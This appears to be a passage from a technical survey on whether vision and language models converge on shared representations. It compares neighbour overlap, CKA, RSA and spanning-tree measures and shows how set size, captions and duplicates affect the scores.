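In the first row, the random differences are small compared with the distance to the boundary, so only items near the boundary can cross it. In the second row, the differences can be 20 times larger than that distance, so they largely determine which items are nearest. Counting 1,000 neighbours moves the boundary back to 0.1 and restores the score. The relation between the two models' distances is the same in all three rows.

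Shi and colleagues therefore attribute the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to the change of scale. If they are right, the score should also be stable in large sets when *k* grows in proportion to *n*. If the small set is a random sample of the large one, the scores from both sets at *k* = *n*/100 estimate how far the models agree on the nearest 1% of samples. Sampling alone should then keep the score roughly stable, so this stability adds little evidence of coarse agreement beyond the original score.

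The overlap of two models need not fall, however. Shi and colleagues conjecture three possible outcomes as a set grows with *k* fixed. The overlap approaches 1 if the two embeddings differ only by a local rescaling of distances. It settles between 0 and 1 if they are related smoothly in some other way, for example by stretching some directions more than others. It approaches 0 if one model separates items that the other places arbitrarily close together. They have not proved this, but it shows why the rate of decline can provide information about the models as well as the set.

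### How fast overlap falls for different models

Shi and colleagues measured the decline on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. They used sets of 256 to 16,384 images, each contained in the next. They compared 15 vision-language pairs, ten pairs of vision models and four pairs of Pythia-410M language models. The two Pythia models in each pair differed only in their random training seed. As the sets grew, the median overlap with ten neighbours fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 for the vision-language pairs.

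They plotted the logarithm of the overlap against the logarithm of *n* and summarised each decline by the slope of a line through the points. A slope of −1 means that the overlap, like the chance level, halves whenever the set doubles in size, and a slope of 0 means that the overlap stays constant.

| Models compared | Median slope | Change when the set doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, different seeds | −0.01 | −1% |
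| Two vision models | −0.21 | −14% |
| Vision and language | −0.57 | −33% |
| Chance level | −1.00 | −50% |

The first row shows that neighbour overlap doesn't necessarily fall sharply in larger sets. Reruns of one language model keep nearly all their agreement as the comparison gets finer. Different vision models lose some, and vision-language pairs lose much more. This supports the argument Koepke and colleagues make from their same-modality pairs and extends it to more models.

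Part of the drop on COCO comes from chance, though. With 256 items, ten neighbours are nearly 4% of the set, so chance alone would give an overlap of 0.039, more than two-fifths of the measured value. Subtracting chance from both the starting and final overlaps reduces the fall from about 11-fold to between six- and sevenfold.

Keeping the relative neighbourhood size (*k*/*n*) the same removed most of the differences in score between set sizes. Median scores for *k* = 100 were within 4% of those for *k* = 10 at the same *k*/*n*, while scores for *k* = 1 differed by up to 19%. Shi and colleagues also repeated the experiment with sentence encoders in place of the language models. The overlap again fell as set size increased in all 15 pairs, and the scores for *k* = 10 and *k* = 100 passed a stability test that they had specified in advance.

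The boundary-crossing theory itself has been tested less. Shi and colleagues planned to use it to predict overlaps on new data, but every method they tried for estimating the necessary quantities failed a preliminary check, so they did not run the test. They correctly predicted the order of the slopes in advance. The other results on the first set of models are measurements that fit the theory rather than confirmed predictions.

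### The level of detail also depends on what the set contains

The number of items is only a rough guide to how close the neighbours are. On COCO, the vision-language overlap fell about 11-fold when the set grew 64-fold. In the experiment with LAION, it fell 17-fold when the set grew almost 15,000-fold. A likely reason is that COCO photographs resemble one another, so each new one may replace an existing neighbour, whereas LAION contains many images, such as patent drawings and cushions, that are too different to replace the neighbours of a lighthouse picture from Wikipedia.

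ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, shows the same effect. Koepke and colleagues used 49 photographs per class, or 49,000 in all, and found that the average similarity between a photograph and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 was 0.89. This was almost as high as the 0.91 they found among a million Wikipedia images. An image's nearest 1% may cover a broad topic in a varied collection, or a single breed in a collection of dog photographs.

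Adding items can raise the overlap. Pairs of vision models had overlaps of 0.48 to 0.68 with one ImageNet photograph per class and 0.73 to 0.82 with twenty, because in every model a photograph's ten nearest neighbours could then all come from its own class. A larger set makes the comparison stricter only if the models differ in how they rank the items competing to be nearest neighbours.

### What remains of each position

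The scores of 0.135 and 0.008 measure agreement at different scales, so the drop doesn't show that the original score was wrong or that the models have less in common than they had in the small set. The disagreement is still real. In the example with random differences of up to 0.02, those differences are present in every row of the table, but only a dense set with few neighbours reveals them. Koepke and colleagues are therefore right that good agreement on the nearest 1% cannot establish a common representation.

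The comparison with same-modality pairs is strong evidence that agreement between a vision model and a language model drops more at fine scales than agreement between two vision models or two language models. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because two language models receive the same caption, whereas a vision model and a language model receive different information about the same scene. For example, the image may show which way a car is facing when the caption does not.

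The evidence also supports a narrower form of the Aristotelian hypothesis. Models agree well above chance on the nearest 1% of a varied set, and among the models that Gröger and colleagues tested, it rises with capability. This agreement should probably count as local for finding pictures of roughly the right subject, but it is much too coarse for identifying a particular picture.

### Reporting k and n

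Papers that report a neighbour-overlap score should also give at least *k*, *n* and the chance level. If the queries are a fixed subset, as in Koepke and colleagues' experiments, the number of queries also matters, because it limits how precisely a small overlap can be measured. With 1,024 queries and one neighbour each, the smallest possible score above zero is about 0.001.

Overlap scores at several neighbourhood sizes are more informative than a single score. On a set of a million items, overlaps for 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 neighbours would show how agreement changes from the nearest 0.001% to the nearest 1%. The same scores for two good models of one modality would show how much of the decline is specific to comparing pictures with text. Researchers using large sets should also describe how they removed duplicates, and preferably check the matches that remain.

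Comparisons between scores from sets of different sizes should use the same relative neighbourhood size and similar kinds of items. A score using ten neighbours among 1,000 photographs can reasonably be compared with one using 100 neighbours among 10,000 photographs from the same collection. The evidence from COCO suggests that a score using one neighbour among 100 photographs is less reliably comparable with either.

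## How captions and one-to-one pairing change the score

A vision model and a language model process different inputs, so the overlap score between them also depends on the text paired with each picture. Herbst and colleagues give an idea of how much the score can vary between collections. They tested three models trained on pictures and text together, which embed both in a single space. The table shows the overlap between each model's picture and text embeddings, using ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pairs.

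| Model | WIT (short, noisy captions) | COCO (concise captions) | DOCCI (long, detailed captions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |

All three models score lowest on WIT, and SigLIP 2 scores more than three times as high on COCO as on WIT. Only Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B scores higher with DOCCI's long captions than with COCO's short ones. The text encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2 accept at most 77 and 64 tokens, so Herbst and colleagues had to split longer captions into chunks and average the embeddings, which may have lowered these two models' overlap. The collections also contain different pictures, so researchers have to keep the pictures the same and change only the captions to isolate the effect of the text.

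### More detailed captions

Huh and colleagues ran a preliminary test with Densely Captioned Images, a collection of photographs with very long descriptions. They had a language model summarise each description to several lengths and found that overlap rose with caption length. A likely reason is that a caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits thousands of photographs, while a longer description fits far fewer.

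Herbst and colleagues shortened DOCCI captions to between about 75% and 10% of their original length, and overlap fell as the captions lost detail. One original caption describes a teddy bear with a ping-pong paddle by its arm and a red, white and green cube between its legs. The shortest version mentions only a paddle and a cube game nearby. Although the scores fell, the ranking of model pairs hardly changed. DINOv2 and DINOv3, when paired with language models trained to produce embeddings, scored above CLIP and SigLIP 2 at every length.

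Longer captions increase agreement only up to a point. Koepke and colleagues had Gemini, a model that accepts images, describe each ImageNet photograph at seven lengths, from one sentence of under 15 words to more than 1,000 words. They compared DINOv2 with 12 language models. Agreement, measured by CKA and RSA, stopped rising at 100 to 250 words, and neighbour overlap followed a similar pattern.

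They also wrote new captions for the original 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. As the captions got richer, RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, with little further gain beyond about 250 words. The original Wikipedia captions gave lower agreement than any of the new ones. Language models also agreed less with each other on the original captions, where RSA between models from two different families was 0.75, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 between language models on Gemini's captions. Some of the low agreement between pictures and text in the original experiment therefore came from the captions. But even with better captions, overlap still fell when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to a million pairs.

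The plateau could mean that the models organise the same information differently, as Koepke and colleagues conclude. But it could also come partly from how researchers embed long texts. They average the embeddings of all the tokens, so a five-word detail in a 500-word description contributes little to the result. The high agreement between language models doesn't rule this out, because averaging could blur the same details in all of them.

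### Several captions for the same picture

Experiments with several captions per item suggest that overlap depends on the form of the text as well as the information in it. *Dynamic Reflections* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared video and language models on 1,024 ten-second clips from VATEX, a collection in which each clip has captions from ten people. The study joined a clip's captions into one text before embedding it. Going from one caption to ten raised overlap by 60% on average, and using more video frames raised it further, to nearly 0.4 in some cases.

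They summarised the results with the formula

overlap = S − a × (frames)^(−α) − b × (captions)^(−β)

where S is the level that the score approaches as frames and captions are added. For the video model VideoMAEv2 and a Gemma 2 language model, S was about 0.41, *b* was 0.13 and β was 1.3. With these values, a second caption adds about 0.08 to the score, and the next eight together add only about 0.05.

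In another test, Zhu and colleagues had Gemini split a single long description of each video into ten short captions. Together, the captions gave higher overlap than the original description. Unless Gemini added facts, the gain came from how the text presented the information.

He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, averaged the embeddings of several captions instead of joining the texts. They measured agreement by how well a linear map from one model's embeddings predicts the other's, rather than by neighbour overlap. On 1,000 COCO photographs, agreement rose with each added human caption, up to all five. When they added paraphrases, the prediction of language embeddings from pictures kept improving up to about ten captions. Paraphrases add no new information about a picture, so part of this gain probably comes from averaging out incidental differences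 in wording. Averaging did not help when they shuffled the captions among the pictures, so it doesn't raise the score for unrelated pairs.

He and colleagues also checked that the agreement depends on content. Turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did not noticeably reduce it. Removing the background reduced it, and removing the foreground objects reduced it more. Scrambling the order of the words in a caption made its embedding much harder to predict from the picture.

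### Why pictures and captions don't match one to one

Neighbour overlap treats a photograph and its caption as the same item. This works best if each photograph has only one caption and each caption fits only one photograph, which is rarely true of real collections. In the English part of WIT, Koepke and colleagues found that 7.1% of captions belonged to more than one image and 24.6% of images had more than one caption. Some content also has no good counterpart in the other modality. Huh and colleagues give the examples of a total solar eclipse, which words may not fully convey, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to photograph.

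Repeated captions can lower the overlap score. After Koepke and colleagues removed duplicate images, the caption "coat of arms" still appeared 2,716 times. A language model gives all these captions the same embedding, so each has 2,715 equally close neighbours, and its ten nearest are an arbitrary selection from them. Even if a vision model placed all the coats of arms together, the expected overlap for these items would be only 10/2,715, or about 0.004. Removing exact repeats solves this, but near-repeats such as "town hall" and "the town hall" cause a milder version of the problem.

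#### The CycleReward experiment

Koepke and colleagues measured the effect with CycleReward, which has 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each text prompt. They kept the queries fixed and added the alternatives one at a time, to only one side of the pairs. An alternative counted as a match if it came from the right source, even if it was not the image or caption in the original pair. The table shows the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA with ten neighbours, and the range of CKA and RSA over the same additions.

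| What they added | Overlap at the start | Overlap at the end | CKA throughout | RSA throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images for each prompt | 0.119 | 0.012 | 0.63–0.66 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Captions for each image | 0.110 | 0.008 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.37–0.40 |

Overlap fell by about 90% or more, while the measures that use all pairwise similarities barely changed. Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with Wikipedia captions that had five different images each, and with images that had five different captions each. Overlap again fell in both directions, so the decline was not specific to generated data.

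#### How alternatives crowd out neighbours

An invented example with *k* = 2 shows why. A vision model and a language model both place four items at the same positions on a line, with lighthouse at 0, harbour at 1, beach at 3 and hill at 7. Each item has the same nearest neighbours in both models, so the overlap is 1. Each caption then gets a second photograph, which the vision model places 0.1 to the right of the first, and a third, another 0.1 to the right. The captions stay where they are.

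| Photographs per caption | Nearest to the lighthouse photograph | Nearest to the lighthouse caption | Overlap over all four items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harbour, beach | harbour, beach | 1.0 |
| 2 | another lighthouse, harbour | harbour, beach | 0.5 |
| 3 | two other lighthouses | harbour, beach | 0.0 |

The original items keep their positions in both models, but the new lighthouse photographs have replaced the harbour and the beach as nearest neighbours. The new photographs can't match anything on the caption's list, because a caption is never its own neighbour. Accepting any photograph from the right source doesn't help, because their source is the lighthouse itself, which the list excludes.

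The same thing happens in CycleReward. Each prompt has 12 images, so every query image has 11 others from the same prompt, enough to fill all ten places on its list. Each image has 11 captions, so every query caption has exactly ten others. If these alternatives are always the nearest items, the overlap must be 0, however well the models agree on everything else. The small scores come from queries whose ten nearest items included something other than these alternatives.

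Raising *k* in proportion to the size of the set, which keeps overlap stable when researchers add new pairs, doesn't prevent this decline. With 1,000 prompts and 12 images each, setting *k* to 1% of the images makes it 120. The image list could then come from only about ten prompts, with 12 images each, while the text list has to contain 120 different prompts.

The fixed-radius version of the score stayed stable in CycleReward. In the invented example, the lighthouse photograph's second-nearest neighbour was originally the beach, at distance 3, so the radius is 3. After the additions, that radius still includes the harbour and the beach, along with the extra lighthouses. This version counts sources instead of individual images and lets a query's own source count as a neighbour in both models, so the overlap stays at 1. The fixed radius may not be the only reason for the stability in the real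 experiment, because the counting rules changed too.

Koepke and colleagues list the decline among their main findings but attribute it to the protocol rather than to real disagreement between the models. The stable CKA and RSA scores support that reading. The experiment is a good reason not to compute ordinary neighbour overlap on data with many captions per image, but it isn't evidence against convergence.

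Extra captions can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on how a study uses them. Zhu and colleagues joined ten captions of each video into one text, which described the video better without changing the number of items. Adding the captions as separate items would have filled the neighbour lists with descriptions of the same video.

### Which pairs go into the evaluation set

A collection with closely matching image-caption pairs will tend to give higher scores than a random sample of the web. He and colleagues tested this with pairs of images generated from the same prompt, where people had chosen the one they preferred. Agreement with the language model was higher for the preferred images, and for COCO captions that CLIP rated as a better match to their photographs. LAION's builders used CLIP to filter its image-text pairs, so LAION scores may be higher than unfiltered web data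 would give.

The number of topics in the set can matter even more. When two models agree only on each item's topic, as in the earlier example, their expected overlap depends on how the 1,024 items divide into topics.

| Make-up of the set | Expected overlap |
|---|---|
| 16 topics of 64 items | 0.16 |
| 32 topics of 32 items | 0.32 |
| One topic of 784 items and 15 topics of 16 items | 0.17 |

Doubling the number of topics doubles the score, although the models still agree on the same thing. Making the topics very unequal hardly changes the average, but about 94% of the shared neighbours then come from the 240 items in the small topics, so the score would mostly describe less than a quarter of the set. Real topics are less separate than this, and studies comparing pictures with text do not seem to have varied category balance on its own.

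The evidence is better on how the choice of pictures affects comparisons between vision models. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 collections of pictures, mainly with CKA. The similarity of a given pair of models changed from one collection to another, most of all for pairs with middling similarity. The ranking of pairs by similarity was more likely to carry over between collections for models trained without labels than for models trained with labels or captions. Architecture and size seemed to affect this much less.

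Results on everyday photographs may not extend to inputs unlike the training data. Ciernik and colleagues found that models with similar representations tended to have similar accuracy on image collections covering a single domain, but this relationship was consistently weak on specialised collections, such as microscope images of tissue. Unfamiliar inputs may also have affected Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision models, which used real photographs even for models trained on synthetic images. Neither study shows how far vision and language models agree on medical scans or technical drawings, where both the pictures and the vocabulary may be unfamiliar.

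### What to report about the data

A paper that reports a cross-modal score should describe its captions as carefully as its models. It should state who or what wrote them, how long they are, and whether anyone selected the pairs for a close match. If a picture has several captions, the paper should explain whether the researchers chose one, joined them or entered them as separate items. It should also give the number of repeated captions and describe the range of subjects, preferably with separate scores for the main categories.

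Repeating the measurement with richer captions for the same pictures would make a low score easier to interpret. So would measuring how well two good language models agree on the captions. If the two models disagree, as they did more often on the original Wikipedia captions, the text may be limiting the agreement with the vision model.

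## How high the overlap is, and what structure the models share

Poor captions account for only part of the low score in the original experiment. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. To decide, we need the scores of pairs of models whose relationship we already know.

### Overlap compared with other pairs of models

Herbst and colleagues measured several such reference pairs, using ten neighbours among 1,024 items. They included untrained networks with random weights, which show how much agreement arises without learning. This baseline differs from shuffling the captions, because an untrained vision model may group pictures with similar colours, and an untrained language model may group captions that share words. The other references were models trained on pictures and text together, and pairs of models of the same modality.

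| Models compared | WIT | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairing | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SigLIP 2 (trained on pairs) | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| CLIP (trained on pairs) | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| Separately trained vision and language models | 0.143 | above 0.3 | above 0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B (trained on pairs) | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |
| Two models of the same modality | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

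On WIT, the separately trained pair reaches a little over a quarter of the same-modality level, and the original 0.16 would be about a third of it. On COCO and DOCCI, the share is about 60%, but the language models differ as well as the captions. The WIT score is for DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B, a language model that generates text. The scores above 0.3 are for DINOv2 or DINOv3 paired with Qwen3-Embedding-8B or NV-Embed-v2, which were trained further to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. The original score therefore understated how much vision and language models can agree, but even the better pairs overlap much less than two models of the same modality. On DOCCI, the order of these groups was the same with 1, 5, 10 and 100 neighbours.

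A reference value is useful only if it comes from the same procedure, because the choice of layers alone can change a score several-fold. When Shi and colleagues took every embedding from the middle of the network, the median overlap on 1,024 COCO images was 0.043 between a vision model and a language model and 0.189 between two vision models. Using the vision model's last layer raised the vision-language overlap to 0.144. They did not test two vision models at the last layer, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the two kinds of pairs would remain.

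The same-modality level is also not a strict upper limit. It is higher for two models from one family than for models with different training, and two vision models have the advantage of receiving the same input. A fairer reference would be the overlap between two sets of captions, written by different people for the same photographs and embedded by one language model. It would show how much agreement is lost because people choose different things to describe. COCO has five captions per photograph, so it could be used for this test. If this overlap were near 0.35, a score of 0.3 between pictures and text would be close to the best we could expect.

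### Why models trained on pairs can score lower

CLIP and SigLIP 2 learned from images paired with text, yet on COCO and DOCCI they show lower neighbour overlap than models that never saw such pairs. This can happen because their training rewards placing an image close to its own caption, and neighbour overlap doesn't measure that closeness.

An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. A model trained on pairs places four photographs and their captions in the same two-dimensional space:

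| Item | Photograph | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| dog on a beach | (4.5, 5) | (5, 4.5) |
| horse on a beach | (−4.5, 5) | (−5, 4.5) |
| dog in snow | (4.5, −5) | (5, −4.5) |
| horse in snow | (−4.5, −5) | (−5, −4.5) |

Every photograph is 0.7 from its own caption and at least 9.5 from any other caption, so the model matches every photograph to its caption. But each photograph's nearest neighbour among the photographs shows the other animal in the same setting, at a distance of 9, while each caption's nearest neighbour among the captions describes the same animal in the other setting, so the overlap with *k* = 1 is 0.

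If training made each photograph's embedding identical to its caption's, the overlap would be 1. Real training leaves the two embeddings far from identical, and a model can match photographs to their captions while the nearest neighbours of each still differ considerably. The overlap in a model trained on photograph-caption pairs is therefore a useful comparison, but not an upper limit.

Joint training doesn't necessarily lower overlap, since Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B also learned to match pictures with text and has the highest picture-text score. Part of the difference may come from the text encoders, which are much smaller in CLIP and SigLIP 2 than in the 8-billion-parameter models. The smaller encoders' limits on caption length may also matter for DOCCI, but hardly for COCO's short captions. The choice of layer explains little, since Herbst and colleagues used the final embeddings of the models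 trained on pairs, and searching for the best layers raised those models' scores by at most 0.016.

A higher overlap also doesn't make DINOv2 and a language model better than CLIP at finding the right caption. They can't do this task at all without a map between their separate spaces. Herbst and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues, who connected separately trained models by training small additional layers on a limited number of pairs, and obtained better results than CLIP. The partial agreement between such models is evidently strong enough to be useful.

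### What vision and language models share on ImageNet

Neighbour overlap can't show what kind of structure the models share. Koepke and colleagues examined this in their ImageNet comparison of DINOv2 with 12 language models, because the class labels let them separate differences between classes from differences within them. They searched for the best layers separately for each pair of models and corrected the scores for chance.

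Agreement between pictures and text was 83% to 92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, which gives most weight to the main directions of variation, and 51% to 58% when measured by RSA, which compares the full ranking of distances. These percentages depend on which vision models serve as the reference. RSA is about 0.95 between vision models from the same family and 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3. Between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, it is 0.55, which is 58% of the first figure and 67% of the second.

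To find out why CKA is so much higher, Koepke and colleagues looked at how it weights the directions. Linear CKA can be written as

CKA = Σ_i Σ_j w_A(i) × w_B(j) × (cosine between direction *i* in A and direction *j* in B)²

Here each direction is a list of the items' positions along it, so directions can be compared between models with different numbers of coordinates. The weight w is the variation along a direction, scaled so that the squared weights in each model add up to 1. Squaring increases the largest directions' share of the total. For example, if one direction has variation 10 and 90 others have variation 1 each, the large one has 10% of the total variation but 53% of the total squared variation (100 of 190).

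On 5,000 photographs, the three largest directions contained 27% of the variation in one model and 31% in the other, but accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. Koepke and colleagues then kept only the largest few directions in both models and recomputed RSA. It peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 as they restored the others, while CKA fell by only 0.01. RSA peaked at three directions in 23 of 24 cases, which covered 12 language models, each tested on individual photographs and on class averages.

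Adding the smaller directions reduced RSA by only 0.02 between two vision models and 0.003 between two language models, so these directions are not just noise. Models of the same modality evidently agree on the variation in them, while vision and language models do not. The measurements don't identify what the three main directions represent, but one probably separates animals from manufactured objects, since ImageNet has hundreds of animal classes.

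### Whether the disagreement is about fine detail

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two modalities agree on the coarse arrangement but organise fine detail differently, and that they differ most where the structure is finest. Their within-class measurement doesn't fit this conclusion well. For each of the 1,000 classes, they computed RSA using only the photographs in that class, which tests whether the models agree on, say, which pictures of one dog breed are most alike. They also averaged the embeddings in each class and compared the averages.

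| What RSA compares | Agreement between pictures and text, relative to vision models |
|---|---|
| Class averages | about 84% (0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar vision pair) |
| Photographs within a class | 77–85% |
| All photographs | 51–58% |

The share is lowest for all photographs together, and about as high within classes as for class averages. If disagreement were greatest in fine detail, the within-class share should be the lowest.

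The reason is probably that different pairs dominate each score. With 15 photographs from each of 1,000 classes, fewer than one pair in a thousand comes from the same class. The score for all photographs therefore depends almost entirely on the distances between individual pictures of different things. A vision model might place a dog on a lawn closer to a truck in a field than to a teapot on a table, because the dog and truck pictures are both mostly green. Class averages remove such details, and the within-class score compares them only among pictures of the same thing.

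RSA also gives every comparison between two distances the same weight. Most pairs of items in a varied collection are unrelated and have similar distances, so many comparisons are near ties, decided by directions along which the representations vary less. Two vision models order these pairs consistently, so their disagreement with language models is real. But much of that disagreement is about how dissimilar unrelated items are, and Huh and colleagues set CKA aside because such differences may not matter.

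The within-class figure is also limited because it is a share of the agreement between vision models within classes. If those models agree less within classes than on the whole collection, the same share means lower absolute agreement. A high rank correlation also doesn't guarantee the same nearest neighbours, since two models can agree on which pictures of a dog breed are broadly alike and still choose different pictures as the closest. The sharp fall in overlap on large sets, which same-modality pairs largely avoid, is therefore better evidence of disagreement over fine detail than the ImageNet figures.

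### Spanning trees as a test of global structure

Gröger and colleagues argued that models converge only on which items are near each other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this conclusion rests on comparing two measures that differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. If only one shows a trend, either difference could be the reason.

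You et al. therefore introduced H₀ skeleton overlap, a global measure that depends on the order of the distances between items but not on their size. It is based on the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. To build the tree, we go through all pairs from the closest to the farthest and link each pair unless earlier links already connect them. A tree for *n* items has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. The name comes from a concept in topology that describes how separate groups of points merge.

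The earlier example of six items on a line shows how it differs from neighbour overlap.

| Model | Positions | Links in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| A | a = 0, b = 1, c = 2.5, d = 6, e = 7.2, f = 9 | ab, bc, cd, de, ef |
| B | as in A, but c = 5 | ab, bc, cd, de, ef |
| C | a = 0, b = 3, c = 1, d = 100, e = 104, f = 101 | ac, bc, bd, df, ef |

Models A and B have the same tree, although their neighbour overlap with *k* = 2 is 0.75. Models A and C have a neighbour overlap of 1 but share only two of five links, so their tree overlap is 0.4.

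You and colleagues applied both measures to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, correcting for chance and for the search over layers. Tree overlap was significantly above chance for every pair and generally rose with model size within each family. The rank correlation between tree overlap and neighbour overlap was 0.968. All 143 pairs of video and language models they tested also exceeded chance on both measures. They conclude that convergence extends from local neighbourhoods to global structure.

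#### The reply by Shi and colleagues

Shi and colleagues reply that tree overlap largely repeats neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. The link from an item to its nearest neighbour is always in the tree, because the item has no other link yet when we reach that pair. These nearest-neighbour links always make up at least half of a tree. In model A, they are ab, bc, de and ef, and the only other link, cd, joins two groups. Both links that A and C share are nearest-neighbour links.

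Shi and colleagues compared 17 vision models with eight language models on 2,047 Wikipedia pairs, once at the middle layers and once at the last. Nearest-neighbour links made up a median of 87.5% of the links shared between the models' trees at the middle layers and 88.9% at the last. But nearest-neighbour links make up 84% to 85% of each tree, so they would be about 85% of the shared links even if those were picked at random from the language model's tree. The high percentage therefore mostly reflects how the trees are built.

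The remaining links, which join separate groups, are better evidence about global structure. The models shared a median of 1.6% of them at the middle layers and 3.5% at the last, compared with 0.1% by chance. The overlap exceeded chance in 93% of pairs at the middle layers and in all pairs at the last. You and colleagues are therefore right that agreement extends beyond nearest neighbours.

It is less clear whether this additional agreement grows with model size. Within the BLOOMZ family, its rank correlation with size was −0.16 at the middle layers and 0.57 at the last. The last-layer correlation wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. On the smaller set of 1,024 pairs, it was 0.72, which would have been significant without that correction. These measurements also rest on very few group-joining links, an average of about five shared per pair of models at the middle layers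 and 11 at the last, so they can't establish a trend or rule one out.

The total tree overlap is also low. Shi and colleagues measured roughly 2% to 5%, or about 40 to 100 shared links out of 2,046. A tree also contains only a tiny part of the global arrangement. For 1,024 items, it links 1,023 of the 523,776 possible pairs, and most of these links are short. Models A and C would keep the same tree overlap if C's two groups were a thousand units apart instead of about a hundred.

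### Agreement on the lengths of shared links

You and colleagues also tested whether models agree on how far apart neighbours are. They divided each model's distances by their 90th percentile, so that differences in overall scale would not matter, and gave each shared neighbour or tree link the weight

weight = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two models. A smaller τ penalises the same mismatch more heavily. The table shows how much of each score remained, along with the weight of a link whose length differs by 10%.

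| τ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap that remained | Tree overlap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores were bound to fall as the test became stricter. The middle row suggests that shared links typically differ in length by about 10%, which is substantial because distances between embeddings vary little. In OpenLLaMA, similarity to the nearest of the 1,024 captions averages 0.50, and it is 0.40 with ten neighbours. These similarities correspond to distances of 1.00 and 1.10, so a 10% mismatch is about as large as the difference between them.

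You et al. give more weight to the trend with model size, which also flattened as τ fell, for both neighbours and trees. They interpret the flattening as a sign that models converge much less in distances than in links. The flattening is statistically significant, but part of it may come from noise, because the models share few links to begin with and, at the strictest settings, only the few shared links with nearly equal lengths affect the score.

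### Whether the models differ only by a rescaling of distances

Spanning trees, like neighbour lists, depend only on the order of distances. Two models could therefore agree on neighbours and trees but not on distances if one model's distances were an increasing function of the other's, such as their squares. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified setting where two models learn the same relation with different training objectives. With enough data, the models agree exactly on the order of distances, but their CKA stays below 1.

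To test whether this explains the difference between real vision and language models, they tried to predict one model's squared distances from the other's with increasingly flexible functions. The table shows the median share of the original discrepancy that each step removed across 136 pairs of models.

| Function | Middle layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all distances by one number | 68.1% | 68.3% |
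| Also add a constant | 19.0% | 14.8% |
| Any increasing function | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| A separate increasing function for each item | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Left unexplained | 10.2% | 12.3% |

Once the distances have a common scale and starting point, allowing any increasing function removes almost none of the remaining discrepancy. Even a separate function for each item, which would keep every neighbour list unchanged, leaves most of it. Shi and colleagues fitted and scored the functions on the same data, which favours the flexible ones, so rescaling probably explains even less than their results suggest.

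The unexplained 10% to 12% is a share of a discrepancy that came mostly from differences in scale. It doesn't mean that the models agree on about 90% of the structure, and it is weak evidence of how well they agree on which items are closer together. RSA is more informative here because it uses only the order of distances, which no increasing rescaling can change. Vision and language models order many distances differently, and Koepke and colleagues' value of 0.55 for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, well below 1, supports this conclusion on different data.

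## Whether agreement shows a common model of reality

Neighbour overlap, CKA and RSA compare models only with one another, so even a perfect score would not show what the models agree about. To link agreement to a model of reality, Huh and colleagues argue that training leaves fewer workable representations as models grow. They then argue that, in a simplified world, the representation that remains records which events tend to occur together.

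### Three pressures towards one representation

Every task and every training example rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on brightness alone, but one that must also name the animals in a picture cannot. Huh and colleagues infer that the more tasks a model must do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Some common training methods amount to many tasks at once. Filling in hidden patches of a picture is a new problem for each choice of patches, and predicting the next word requires handling whatever the text is about.

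Increasing model size is a second pressure toward convergence. If there is a best representation for some objective, a small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks may settle on different approximations. Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to come close to the best representation even if their architectures differ.

Two large networks could still reach the same answers through different internal representations, some of them needlessly complicated. Huh and colleagues respond by appealing to a simplicity bias, the tendency of deep networks to find simple ways of fitting their data, which they expect to be stronger in bigger networks. Part of this bias comes from explicit penalties such as *weight decay*, which discourages large weights during training.

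However, the solutions in a smaller set need not be similar. Suppose a network computes its outputs as weighted sums of the coordinates in its last embedding. If we double one coordinate of every embedding and halve the weights that apply to it, the outputs stay the same but the distances between items change. More data cannot rule out this rescaling, and neither can more tasks if each has its own set of weights.

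Shi and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it using only weighted sums. They trained pairs of networks from different starting points. Without a penalty on the weights, none of the 48 pairs at any sample size met their thresholds for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, and neither did any of 500 pairs in the infinite-data limit. With a penalty (weight decay), or when the networks started from small weights, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples. More data produced agreement only when something else, such as the penalty or the starting point, limited the choice among equivalent solutions.

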